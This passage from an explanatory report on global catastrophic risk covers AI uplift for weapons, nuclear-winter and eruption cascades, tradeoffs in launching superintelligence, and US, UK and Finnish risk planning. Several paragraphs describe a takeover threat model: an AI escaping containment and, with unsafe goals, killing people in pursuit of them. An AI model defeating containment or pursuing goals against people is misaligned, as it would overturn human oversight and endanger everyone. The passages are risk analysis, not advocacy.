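| OpenAI's o3 model against virology experts at solving laboratory problems | The model beat 94% of the experts | Good advice is only part of making a weapon |
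| AI without safeguards against internet access alone, on stand-ins for weapons work | AI helped substantially, whereas earlier trials found little or no effect | Only larger trials could confirm the result |
| A biological AI model's ability to design a virus from scratch | It produced a significantly modified virus | The virus infects bacteria, not people |
| Whether 375 biological AI tools had safeguards | Only 3% had any | Availability says little about who uses the tools |

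These tests show that AI gives relevant help, but they don't measure how much more likely an attack becomes. Testing that directly might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless stand-ins. Some experts think most novices would still fail because equipment and regulated materials are hard to get and the procedures are complex to carry out. Others disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills.

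In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models were dangerous in this way, but could not rule it out. Today's models are considerably stronger than those tested, so the test results probably understate how much a model without safeguards could now help.

Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their cyber operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same tools, however, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

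Several steps also separate a cyberattack from a global catastrophe. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 works on resilience to catastrophes, describes how one might lead to the other. A coordinated attack would have to disable electricity across a continent or more for a long period. Food storage and transport would then fail, and farms would run short of fertiliser. Some measurements support the first step, from AI to more capable attackers, but the rest is hypothetical.

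*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, makes a similar distinction. It describes the use of AI in cyberweapons as already underway and its use for biological or chemical weapons as possible. These judgements could be wrong in either direction. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes judgements like these easier to check, because it ends with nine testable predictions about the first such attack.

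### From war or eruption to famine

Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted in 1815 and put enough sulphur into the air to dim the sun. Temperatures and harvests fell even in places far from the volcano, and fish catches fell in many regions. Jehn and colleagues credit imports from Russia with averting famine in Europe.

A large nuclear war could start the same sequence with smoke in place of sulphur. Less sunlight means colder weather, changed rainfall and a shorter growing season. Crops fail, governments that fear shortages ban exports, and countries that import their food may go hungry even if their own fields are unharmed. The remedy that worked after Tambora might not be available, because Russia, like the United States and Canada, is a major grain exporter and among the places most at risk in a nuclear winter.

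Other systems would be failing at the same time. Deeper frost could damage most drinking-water infrastructure north of 25° latitude, a line that runs just south of Miami. Wind and solar power would produce less, and most fisheries would catch less. People trying to improvise new sources of food would therefore have less water and electricity.

The physical half of this chain is fairly well supported for volcanoes, since tree rings and other records preserve evidence of the cooling that followed past eruptions. For nuclear war, the evidence depends on models, and researchers still disagree about questions such as how badly a smaller war would damage the ozone layer. People's behavior afterwards is even harder to predict. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath of a catastrophe the largest area of uncertainty in the subject, and think researchers have studied it much less than the causes.

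A moderate event can start a cascade. The Hunga Tonga eruption of 2022 was the most intense that modern instruments have recorded, with a plume 55 km high. It cut Tonga's communication cables but did little damage elsewhere, because it happened in the middle of the Pacific. A smaller eruption could do more harm worldwide if it happened at a "pinch point", a region such as South-East Asia or the Mediterranean where shipping routes, cables and other infrastructure converge near volcanoes.

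### Remedies that create new risks

Nuclear power lowers the risk of extreme climate change, but it could raise the risk of nuclear war. A country that builds reactors may also build plants to enrich uranium for them, and those plants can also make material for bombs. Neighbours that are unsure of its intentions may start their own weapons programmes, and each additional nuclear-armed state adds to the ways a nuclear war could begin. *Cross-Risk Evaluation & Prioritization*, a page from Baum and Barrett's institute, GCRI, uses nuclear power as its example of a risk-risk tradeoff, an action that lowers one risk and raises another. The effect surely varies by country, since a new reactor in a state that already has nuclear weapons adds little to the danger.

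Nuclear explosives could also deflect an asteroid. The chance that a 10 km asteroid strikes in any given century is about one in a million, while Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at one in a thousand. On these two risks alone, keeping explosives ready for asteroids would do more harm than good if it raised the risk from nuclear war by more than about a thousandth of its present level.

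Some tradeoffs are avoidable. Wind and solar power reduce climate risk, but Jehn and colleagues count heavy reliance on them as a weakness if something blocks the sun. Fossil fuels would still work without sunlight, but they add to climate risk, and countries that import them would lose their supply if trade stopped. Hydroelectric and geothermal power reduce climate risk and would hold up better if sunlight were blocked, although not every country has suitable rivers or hot rock.

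### Launching an AI to remove other risks

The largest such tradeoff may come from AI. An artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than people, might cause a global catastrophe if its goals were unsafe, but if they were safe, it might prevent other catastrophes by solving problems that people cannot. If people kept it contained, the outcome would depend on what they used it for. Baum and Barrett conclude that a decision to launch one should account for the risk of not launching it. By this argument, which Baum first developed in 2014, the case for building a very powerful AI is stronger when the other risks are high.

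Suppose that launching the system carries a chance p of existential catastrophe, that all other threats together carry a risk r over the period, and that a safe system would remove a fraction f of that risk. The chance of survival is then

(1 − p)(1 − (1 − f)r) with a launch, and 1 − r without one.

If a safe system would remove all the other risks, f is 1 and launching is safer whenever p is smaller than r. If it would remove only some of them, p has to be even smaller for launching to be safer.

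Ord's figures for the threats other than AI combine to nearly 7%, and his figure for AI is 10%. If 10% were the risk of a launch, launching would be more dangerous than not launching, even if the system removed every other threat. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38% and the total at 1%, which leaves about 0.6% for everything else. On those numbers, launching would be safer if the system removed more than about three-fifths of the other risks. But both AI estimates include the possibility that nobody builds such a system this century, so an actual launch would be riskier than this comparison suggests.

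One objection is that the argument can justify haste. A developer who wants to launch can point to pandemics and nuclear weapons and describe every delay as dangerous. Baum and Barrett say that assessments of such tradeoffs are very sensitive to the numbers used, and a developer with money or prestige at stake may choose numbers that favor launching.

However, the argument supports haste much less once waiting is an option. If the other threats add up to nearly 7% per century, waiting for one year adds about 0.07% of risk. With a launch risk of 10%, a year of safety work would make up for the delay if it reduced that risk by just 0.06 percentage points, to 9.94%. Someone can believe that a safe superintelligence would end every other existential threat and still favour a long delay.

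Waiting to launch is riskier if the other risks are rising quickly, or if a less careful competitor would launch first. The second possibility is the stronger argument for speed, but every competitor can make the same argument about the others. Because that argument depends on rivalry, an agreement between the competitors would affect the decision about when to launch far more than a better estimate of the risk from asteroids or disease.

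### Prevention, response and resilience

The links between threats are a reason to look for measures that work against several of them. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence:

- **Prevention** makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts.
- **Response** stops it from becoming a severe global catastrophe.
- **Resilience** makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

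A threat causes extinction only if it begins, grows into a global catastrophe, and then kills everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody releases an engineered pathogen this century, a 20% chance that the outbreak then becomes a global catastrophe, and a 5% chance that such a catastrophe leads to extinction. The risk of extinction is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Halving any of the three chances halves that risk, so a funder concerned only with extinction should choose whichever is cheapest to halve. Prevention also spares the victims of outbreaks that would never have threatened the species.

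Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it is usually best to invest significantly in every layer of defence. This makes sense if the first money spent on a layer achieves more than later money. It is compatible with the earlier case for concentrating a small budget on one threat, because a funder can pay for several layers of defence against that threat.

The best form of prevention depends on how a threat starts. Natural hazards call for research and detection, accidents for fail-safe systems, and wars for cooperation. Some measures, such as regular searches for new risks and clear routes for warnings to reach the people in charge, also cover dangers that nobody has identified yet. These general measures can have side effects. For example, holding people responsible for creating a risk gives them a reason to avoid it but can also give them a reason to hide it.

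Some preventive measures reduce more risks than others. The New START treaty limited only American and Russian nuclear weapons. Better relations between the two countries would make both nuclear and biological war less likely, and Baum and Barrett argue that peaceful ways of settling disputes reduce every kind of large-scale violence. Better relations might also reduce the risk from AI if rivalry makes developers careless, but that link, described above, is conjectural.

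Cleaner indoor air, drugs that work against many viruses and better disease surveillance would help whether a pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker with an AI system. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders to stop an attacker from obtaining dangerous sequences, but this does nothing about a natural outbreak. Bengio and colleagues think AI will probably be part of the defence, because it can help detect pathogens and develop vaccines faster.

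### What breadth is worth

A measure that reduces several risks can be worth paying more for. With the earlier invented risks of 10%, 5% and 2%, reducing the largest by a tenth raises the chance of surviving all three by 0.9 percentage points, while reducing each by a tenth raises it by almost 1.6 points. A funder should therefore be willing to pay up to two-thirds more for the broader measure.

Measures that reduce several risks are also somewhat less sensitive to errors in the risk estimates. The table shows how many percentage points of risk three hypothetical measures would remove, using the figures from Ord and the superforecasters.

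| Measure | Ord's figures | Superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the engineered pandemic risk by a tenth | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| Cuts the nuclear war risk by a tenth | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Cuts both by a tenth | 0.34 | 0.008 |

Someone who trusted Ord's estimates and funded the pandemic measure would gain very little if the superforecasters were right. The broad measure does well whether Ord or the superforecasters are right. Baum and Barrett make the point more generally, saying that when one action reduces two risks, it matters less which risk is larger. They add that the size of the risks still matters when comparing different actions. In this example, the broad measure removes about 40 times as much risk on Ord's figures as on the superforecasters', which could easily decide whether it is worth funding.

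Real figures for the costs and effects of such measures are scarce. Baum and Barrett list clean energy, technology governance, arms control and resilience as measures that each address several risks, but they do not give costs or estimate how far any of them would reduce the total risk. Their list is a good guide to where broad measures might exist, but readers cannot tell from it which ones are good value.

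### Emergency food and spare capacity

Resilience is the broadest of these measures. A society can try to keep functioning during a catastrophe, or help survivors manage if the wider economy collapses.

Keeping a society going depends partly on spare capacity. Many companies hold little stock and rely on deliveries arriving just in time. A war, a pandemic or an eruption could stop those deliveries by destroying factories, halting ships or keeping workers at home, and spare capacity would help in each case. Other measures protect against fewer dangers. For example, engineers can harden an electricity grid against solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, but this does nothing against a virus. Spare capacity costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a company that pays for it may lose business to one that does not. Governments would probably have to require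 it or pay for it.

Food matters in nearly every scenario. Jehn and colleagues describe several ways to produce it with little sunlight:

- People could farm seaweed, especially in parts of the Pacific, where it might supply a significant share of the world's calories.
- Factories could grow protein-rich microbes on methane.
- Heavily forested regions could grow edible fungi on wood.
- Paper mills, breweries and biorefineries could switch to making food.

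Industry has made comparable changes before. American car makers produced fighter planes in the Second World War, and manufacturers quickly made far more disinfectant during the Covid-19 pandemic. A rapid switch to emergency food would need engineering designs, fast construction methods and competent organisers. Preparing the designs in advance should be much cheaper than keeping factories idle for decades, and the same designs could be used after a nuclear war, an eruption or an asteroid impact. Stockpiles could feed people while factories switched production. One proposal is to put them in the equatorial Andes, which are high enough to escape tsunamis and would lose less sunlight than many other places.

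Preparing for one catastrophe can leave a country more exposed to another. An island can close its borders in a pandemic, and the sea would moderate its climate in a nuclear winter, but it may run out of fuel and medicine if trade stops. Many islands also have volcanoes, and their coasts are exposed to tsunamis from an asteroid impact. Jehn and colleagues found no place that is resilient to every catastrophe they considered. Australia came closest, with plenty of food, varied climates and a long growing season, but its alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war.

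That result is only a rough guide. The reviewers counted how often the literature mentioned each country or described qualities it has, and one mention was enough for a factor to count. They present their conclusions about countries as illustrations, not a ranking.

There is some real-world evidence that social conditions matter too. During the Covid-19 pandemic, more democratic island nations had fewer deaths, and among non-island places, those with lower income inequality had less excess mortality. These are correlations from one pandemic, and equal societies differ from unequal ones in many other ways, but they do suggest that a stockpile is less useful if people don't trust whoever distributes it.

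### Better group decisions

Nearly every measure depends on groups of people noticing a danger and agreeing on what to do. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that making groups better at this would help against many threats at once. By collective intelligence they mean a group's ability to combine information spread among its members.

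Experiments suggest that some groups are better at this than others. When researchers gave small groups a range of tasks, from brainstorming to moral reasoning, groups that did well on one tended to do well on others. A single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance. How members interacted mattered more than their individual skill, and groups did better when people spoke for roughly equal amounts of time. Mixing people with different knowledge often helped too. Discussion sometimes improved answers and sometimes made people copy one another's mistakes.

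Other results are closer to what a catastrophe would require. A prediction market, in which people bet on future events, forecast epidemic disease rates more accurately than extrapolation from past trends. In another contest, teams had to find ten weather balloons placed across the United States. The winning team found all ten within nine hours by rewarding people both for finding balloons and for recruiting others. Yang and Sandberg think similar methods could locate infected people or dangerous objects in a crisis.

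This evidence about forecasting and searching is encouraging, but Yang and Sandberg do not estimate how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if groups made better decisions. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether the findings apply to urgent decisions that affect a vast population. They also hope that conflicting interests can strengthen a group if it combines its members' views well. Their example is a school of fish, which senses more of its surroundings than any one fish can. The comparison is less convincing for nuclear-armed rivals, which may fully understand a danger and still want opposite things.

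The idea is still worth pursuing because better forecasting could be fairly cheap, and a government can find out whether it works without waiting for a catastrophe. An agency can compare its predictions with what happened and change its methods.

### Catastrophes that leave no survivors

Resilience can do little against a catastrophe that kills everyone at once. Baum and Barrett think that only a small portion of global catastrophic risks are like this. Their two examples are a physics experiment that destroys Earth and its surroundings, and a superintelligence that kills everyone in pursuit of its goals, however hard people resist. Food stores and spare transformers would not help in either case. Resilience, the last of the three layers, would have a 100% chance of failing, so only prevention and response can reduce these risks.

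A few dangers on the list can make up much of the total risk. AI alone accounts for about three-fifths of the total on Ord's figures and nearly two-fifths on the superforecasters'. If most AI catastrophes would leave no survivors, even perfect resilience would leave much of the total risk in place. But AI could also cause disasters that people survive, for example by helping someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and resilience would help in those cases.

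Defence in depth against a takeover therefore has to come earlier. Baum and Barrett describe a chain of conditions that must all hold for the catastrophe to happen: someone creates an AI that improves itself to the point of superintelligence, attempts to contain it fail, its designers fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't adopt safe goals by itself, and neither people nor another AI deters it. Each condition gives people an opportunity to prevent the catastrophe. The safeguards might not be independent, though, since a system clever enough to defeat one might defeat the others too.

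*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, suggests that general resilience might indirectly reduce the risk of extinction, because a civilisation that avoids or copes with lesser catastrophes will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when an extinction threat appears. For instance, a government dealing with famine is unlikely to supervise AI developers well. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect, and a rich and stable civilisation might also develop dangerous technology sooner.

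### The case for studying the whole system

Much of the research on these threats examines one hazard at a time. Critics argue that this overlooks the weaknesses that turn a shock into a catastrophe. A volcanic eruption that inconveniences a society with ample food might be a disaster for one that imports most of its food. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a growing body of work in which existential catastrophes result from many ordinary weaknesses interacting, without a single dramatic cause. Yang and Sandberg compare civilisation to a tightrope walker, for whom a balancing pole may be more useful than trying to stop each gust of wind, because the pole helps against most causes of a fall.

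Separate studies of each hazard can miss their combined risk and the measures that would reduce several of them. Suppose an electricity grid depends on a few large transformers that take a long time to replace, and a solar storm, a cyberattack or an explosion could each disable them. Specialists on each hazard might reasonably call their own risk small, and none of them would be responsible for adding the risks together. Someone studying the grid would easily see that spare transformers protect against all three.

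The usual reply is that systemic accounts are hard to quantify or act on. Almost any social problem can be connected to human extinction through enough intermediate steps. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that such pathways from present-day AI are possible, but they may still be extremely unlikely. Jehn and colleagues planned to record the same features for every work they reviewed, but found the framework unwieldy and wrote a narrative summary instead. They concluded that societies are generally more resilient if they are richer, more democratic and less unequal. These are worthwhile goals anyway, but an emergency agency could not follow them as instructions, and nobody knows how much each would reduce the risk.

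The critics are right that a list of hazards does not show a society's weak points well, but the systemic approach is most useful when it identifies specific ones, such as a transformer, a port or a crowded shipping route. A government can find out what spare transformers cost and which hazards they protect against. It has no comparable way to buy social cohesion, though cohesion may matter more.

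## How national governments assess and plan for catastrophic risks

A government can protect weak points, such as an electricity grid, only if someone is responsible for finding them. The United States has gone further than most countries in making this a legal duty. Since December 2022, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act has required the federal government to assess existential and global catastrophic risks together and to plan for their effects on civilians.

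### What the American law requires

The Act, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. A permanent collapse that left survivors would therefore count only as a global catastrophic risk. The Act's examples of threats are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies.

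The duty falls on the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the department's disaster relief agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must consult sixteen sets of officials, including the president's national security adviser and the head of NASA. The first report to Congress was due within a year, and another is due every ten years after that. Each must contain expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years. The Act asks for estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but makes no such exception for the cumulative estimates.

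The Act also requires the department to add an annex to each of the federal agencies' existing joint operational plans for emergencies, explaining how the government would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several layers of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or cannot help for some other reason. These assumptions would suit a nuclear war, a supervolcano or a very severe cyberattack, so a good annex would add resilience against several threats.

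The timetable is weak because the U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex. FEMA must lead an exercise to test the plan within a year after the annex is in place, and the department must report to Congress within a year after the exercise, so a delay to the annex delays both. The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and it sets aside no money for the work.

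An earlier draft of the Act in the U.S. Congress would have required the president to create an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, this committee would have assessed the risks, judged whether plans for keeping the government running were adequate for each one, and written the response strategy. The final Act omits the committee and leaves coordination to Homeland Security and FEMA, which have many other duties.

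### The 2024 assessment

The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards, including one emerging technology, AI. Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned it from a research centre run by RAND, a non-profit policy institute. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, says it was published around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the first report to Congress was due.

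The team reviewed unclassified research published between January 2013 and September 2023. For each hazard, it described how a catastrophe could unfold, how bad it would be and what people could do about it. It judged consequences in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, which includes health and control over one's surroundings. An event that killed few people could still count as a catastrophe if it stopped civil society from functioning. The highest level on the scale for deaths is "billions or more", so the scale does not distinguish a war that killed half of humanity from extinction.

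The main findings of Willis and colleagues on likelihood, evidence and trends were as follows.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Change over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
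| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Asteroids and comets | Once in about 10 million years for an object 3 km across | Good geological and astronomical records | Constant or decreasing |
| Supervolcanoes | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weak on when, where and their global effects | Constant |

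Even the natural hazards are less settled than the table suggests, since other estimates make supervolcanic eruptions two to nine times rarer.

Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk has been growing and will probably continue to grow. They attributed this to new technology, immature international governance, stalled human development and interactions between the hazards. But they did not estimate the total risk or how much it has grown.

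Willis and colleagues had two reasons for not relying on probabilities. The evidence for most of the hazards is sparse, and surveying experts would not fix that. The hazards also arise from such different processes that comparing them by a single number would hide more than it revealed. They preferred to describe the steps by which each catastrophe might happen, because this shows where people could intervene and lets planners test a measure against many possible futures.

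These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but not to omit the total. The Act calls for a total, and a wide range would have been more useful to Congress than no estimate. Members cannot tell from six separate descriptions whether the total risk is closer to 1% or 17%, or which hazard contributes most to it.

The findings on AI are the most outdated. Willis and colleagues saw AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years, and described such scenarios as philosophical thought exercises. The two references they cite for this judgement are about AI consciousness and whether language models gain new abilities suddenly, not about a takeover. They also mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run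 outcome, such as extinction.

The lack of evidence in 2023 only weakly supported a claim about the early 2050s. Much of the evidence on how useful AI is to people who want to make a pathogen or attack a computer network has appeared since then, and the law does not require another assessment until 2033. A ten-year interval between assessments is far too long for AI, though it may be reasonable for supervolcanoes.

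The assessment's advice on planning depends on how well people understand a hazard and how far its effects would spread. FEMA could start planning now for small asteroids, hurricanes made worse by climate change and the local effects of a large eruption. Global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI with harmful goals require research, international agreements and new institutions. The government is therefore best prepared to plan for the events least likely to end civilisation. Willis and colleagues partly address this problem by recommending measures that work against many hazards, such as civil defence and stronger local communities.

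### What happened next

By late 2026 there was no public evidence of the annex, an exercise held under the Act, or a budget for either. The government may have done some of this work in secret.

FEMA runs a large national exercise every two years. The Congressional Research Service briefing *National Level Exercises* (2026) describes the two most recent. The 2024 exercise simulated a hurricane in Hawaii, with cyberattacks on Guam disrupting supplies. The latest began in April 2026, will end in 2027, and simulates a terrorist group's cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The briefing does not connect either exercise to the Act.

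The 2026 scenario overlaps with the Act's assumption that infrastructure has failed, but it is much less clear whether it tests what happens when state governments fail too. Senior members of the National Security Council often set the priorities, so FEMA does not choose the theme itself. The results are not public. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that FEMA had no formal way of tracking the lessons from its exercises. The department has since introduced one.

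FEMA may also have less capacity for this work in future. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency has reported staff shortages, operational strain and insufficient disaster funds. The service's report *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, which covers emergencies outside ordinary disaster law, asks whether FEMA will still be able to coordinate the federal response to major incidents.

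One bill would move FEMA out of Homeland Security and make it a cabinet-level agency. It passed a House committee by 57 votes to 3. But as of February 2026, the full House had not voted on it and nobody had introduced it in the Senate, according to the *Legislative Update* (2026) from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers. Both this bill and the May 2026 recommendations of the president's FEMA Review Council would give the states more responsibility. That may work well for floods, but it fits poorly with the Act, whose plan has to work when the states can barely function.

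### Britain and Finland

The United Kingdom assesses more risks over a much shorter period. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, compiles a secret national risk assessment and a public version, the National Risk Register, whose 2023 edition covers 89 risks. Each risk is the responsibility of a lead department. Officials estimate the chance of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes the most extreme possibilities. They look two years ahead for attacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural disasters.

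Britain's list of national risks does not include human extinction. Its highest impact category starts at 1,000 deaths, so it could include both a severe heatwave and a nuclear winter. AI appears mainly as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over a long time, and officials analyse chronic risks separately.

Finland bases its planning on the functions that a society has to keep going, such as defence, energy supply and health care. Ministries, local authorities, companies and voluntary groups share the work, and a Security Committee helps coordinate it. The Interior Ministry compiles a national risk assessment every three to five years, but no single body is in charge of reducing the overall risk. The assessment does not cover human extinction or the loss of control over AI. Finland also keeps emergency stocks of grain, fuel and medical supplies, and it has shelter space for about 4.8 million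 of its 5.6 million people. These stocks and shelters would be useful in several catastrophes that the assessment leaves out.

New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argued in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2023 that national assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks. They also showed that the ranking of risks depends on choices that governments rarely justify, including the time horizon and the scenario chosen to represent each hazard. For example, a risk of 17% per century is 0.9% over five years. They found that global catastrophes matter far more than their absence from these assessments suggests, even if a government discounts future harm heavily and counts only people alive today.

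The choice of scenario can be just as misleading. Britain's 2017 risk register rated pandemic influenza as a very serious danger, but gave a death toll of up to 100 for an outbreak of a new infectious disease. Covid-19, which was a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people there.

Local emergency services use these lists to decide what to prepare for in the next few years, so a short horizon suits them, and an entry on extinction would be of little use to them. Governments should cover the largest risks in a second assessment with a longer horizon, as the American law requires.

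### The ordinary case for spending more

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) think that a democratic government cannot base its policy on the value of future generations, because many voters do not give those generations overwhelming weight, and a government that did might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules, is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, a government can justify this spending without settling Thorstad's dispute about the value of the far future.

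Shulman and Thornley make the following calculation for the United States:

1. Over the next hundred years, they put the risk of catastrophe at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. All three figures come from Ord, and the nuclear one is much higher than his 0.1% because humanity could recover from most nuclear wars. If the risks are independent, the total risk is about 17%.
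2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% per decade.
3. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a population of under nine billion. An American's chance of dying in one this decade is then at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or about 1%. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
4. They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would reduce the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.
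5. This would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. In a population of 330 million, it saves 181,500 lives on average.
6. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
7. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
8. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them is $517 billion.

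The package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, stronger checks on nuclear agreements and research on AI safety. The $7 million figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, which researchers can estimate from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. This figure is the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses.

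The calculation is also cautious in treating the whole cost as due at the start, using the highest standard discount rate and leaving out everyone outside the United States. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the least well-supported number. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match everything we know about our own, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. No trial or historical record supports this judgement.

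The starting risk estimates are also open to doubt. Ord's AI figure includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, whereas the calculation assumes that at least five billion people die. Shulman and Thornley also concede that AI and pandemics may be less dangerous in this decade than in later ones.

Working backwards shows how much these doubts matter. The package must reduce the risk by at least 0.077 percentage points to be worth $400 billion to Americans alive today. How large a share of the total risk that is depends on which estimate of the risk is right.

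| Estimate of the risk | Risk per decade | Share the package has to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | 1.85% | 4% |
| Superforecasters' 9% for a catastrophe by 2100 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Superforecasters' 1% for extinction by 2100 | 0.13% | 60% |

The superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe that kills five billion people would fall between their two figures, because their tournament defined a catastrophe as killing at least a tenth of humanity. A package that removes 6% of the risk seems achievable, but one that removes 60% does not.

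The measures covered by the $400 billion also differ greatly in cost. Shulman and Thornley itemise $320 billion in costs, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics. The AI work would cost up to $10 billion, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.002 percentage points. That is only about 4% of the decade's AI risk, even using the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

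The pandemic measures can also be justified without forecasting unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, a risk of roughly 1% a year. Reducing that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. One pandemic in a century is weak evidence for a rate, and nobody has shown that these measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics, but both assumptions are easier to check than a forecast about AI.

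The case for spending more therefore holds even if the probabilities are quite doubtful, especially for the cheaper measures, though the case for the whole $400 billion package is less secure. Some measures could be too expensive for one country but worthwhile for several. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would fail their cautious test for the United States alone but could pass if other countries shared the cost.

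Another objection is that cost-benefit analysis rarely persuades voters or politicians, and some people find it repellent to put a price on lives. The analysis is more useful to officials who have to show that a programme is worth its cost. But American officials cannot do this analysis with the figures in their government's own assessment, which gives no total and no probability for AI. They could still calculate, as in the table above, how effective a measure would have to be to justify its cost.

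### Who should be responsible for the total?

Neither Britain nor the United States has an official in charge of reducing the total risk. Departments handle particular hazards, and a coordinator combines their work. Covid-19 showed some of the weaknesses of this arrangement, and what kind of preparation is useful against a hazard planners did not expect.

Britain's pandemic plan dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The plan was mostly about coping with an outbreak's effects and had little on preventing its spread, so officials had to improvise mass testing and lockdowns. The health department led pandemic planning, although much of the response involved schools, businesses and borders. The inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office lead on emergencies that affect the whole of government,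 and that an independent body advise on preparedness.

The United States rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2019, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge. Although the exercise involved a different virus, it revealed a weakness that also affected the Covid-19 response. There was too little time to fix the problem, and it remained in March 2020, when FEMA took over coordination of the response from the health department.

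Other preparations carried over better to Covid-19. After an outbreak of the disease MERS in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that laboratories could quickly use new tests in an emergency, and it had a Covid-19 test within weeks. This preparation carried over fairly easily because coronaviruses cause both diseases. Finland opened its emergency stores of medical equipment, which it had built up for wars and other crises as well as epidemics. But the agency that runs the stores also bought masks from China that were unsuitable for hospitals, and its head resigned.

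These cases suggest that supplies, laboratories, legal powers and a clear chain of command help against more hazards than a detailed plan for a single hazard does. They come from a single pandemic, so they are weak evidence about a nuclear war or an AI takeover. But they support assigning someone to find capacities that several departments need and none would pay for alone.

The case against a central office is partly about authority. Willis and colleagues favour "polycentric" governance, in which many independent bodies each have partial authority and together cover the whole task. Homeland Security has no authority to tell the Pentagon how to manage nuclear weapons, and would probably give poor direction if it did.

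A central office could also be too busy to look ahead. FEMA's 2020 national exercise was supposed to test the response to a cyberattack, but the agency cancelled most of it to deal with Covid-19. An organisation that manages current disasters will always have a good reason to postpone work on unlikely ones. This is a reason to keep long-term risk assessment separate from disaster relief, but the American law combines them.

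A small office close to the head of government would probably be better. It could publish a single range for the total risk, update the AI part every year and require each department to explain in writing what it is doing about its share. The departments would keep their experts and budgets. The interagency committee in the earlier American bill was closer to this than what Congress passed, although senior officials from competing departments might have struggled to agree on a number.

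## Cooperation between states on different threats

A government that plans well for catastrophes may still do little to prevent them, because most of the benefit would go to other countries. Suppose a measure costs one country 10 and yields 3 to each of ten countries, including the one that pays. The world gains 20, but the country that pays loses 7. A purely self-interested government would not pay for the measure alone, although all ten countries would gain if each paid 1.

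Within a country, the state can solve this problem with taxes. No world government can tax countries, so they have to volunteer.

### Why agreements are hard to keep

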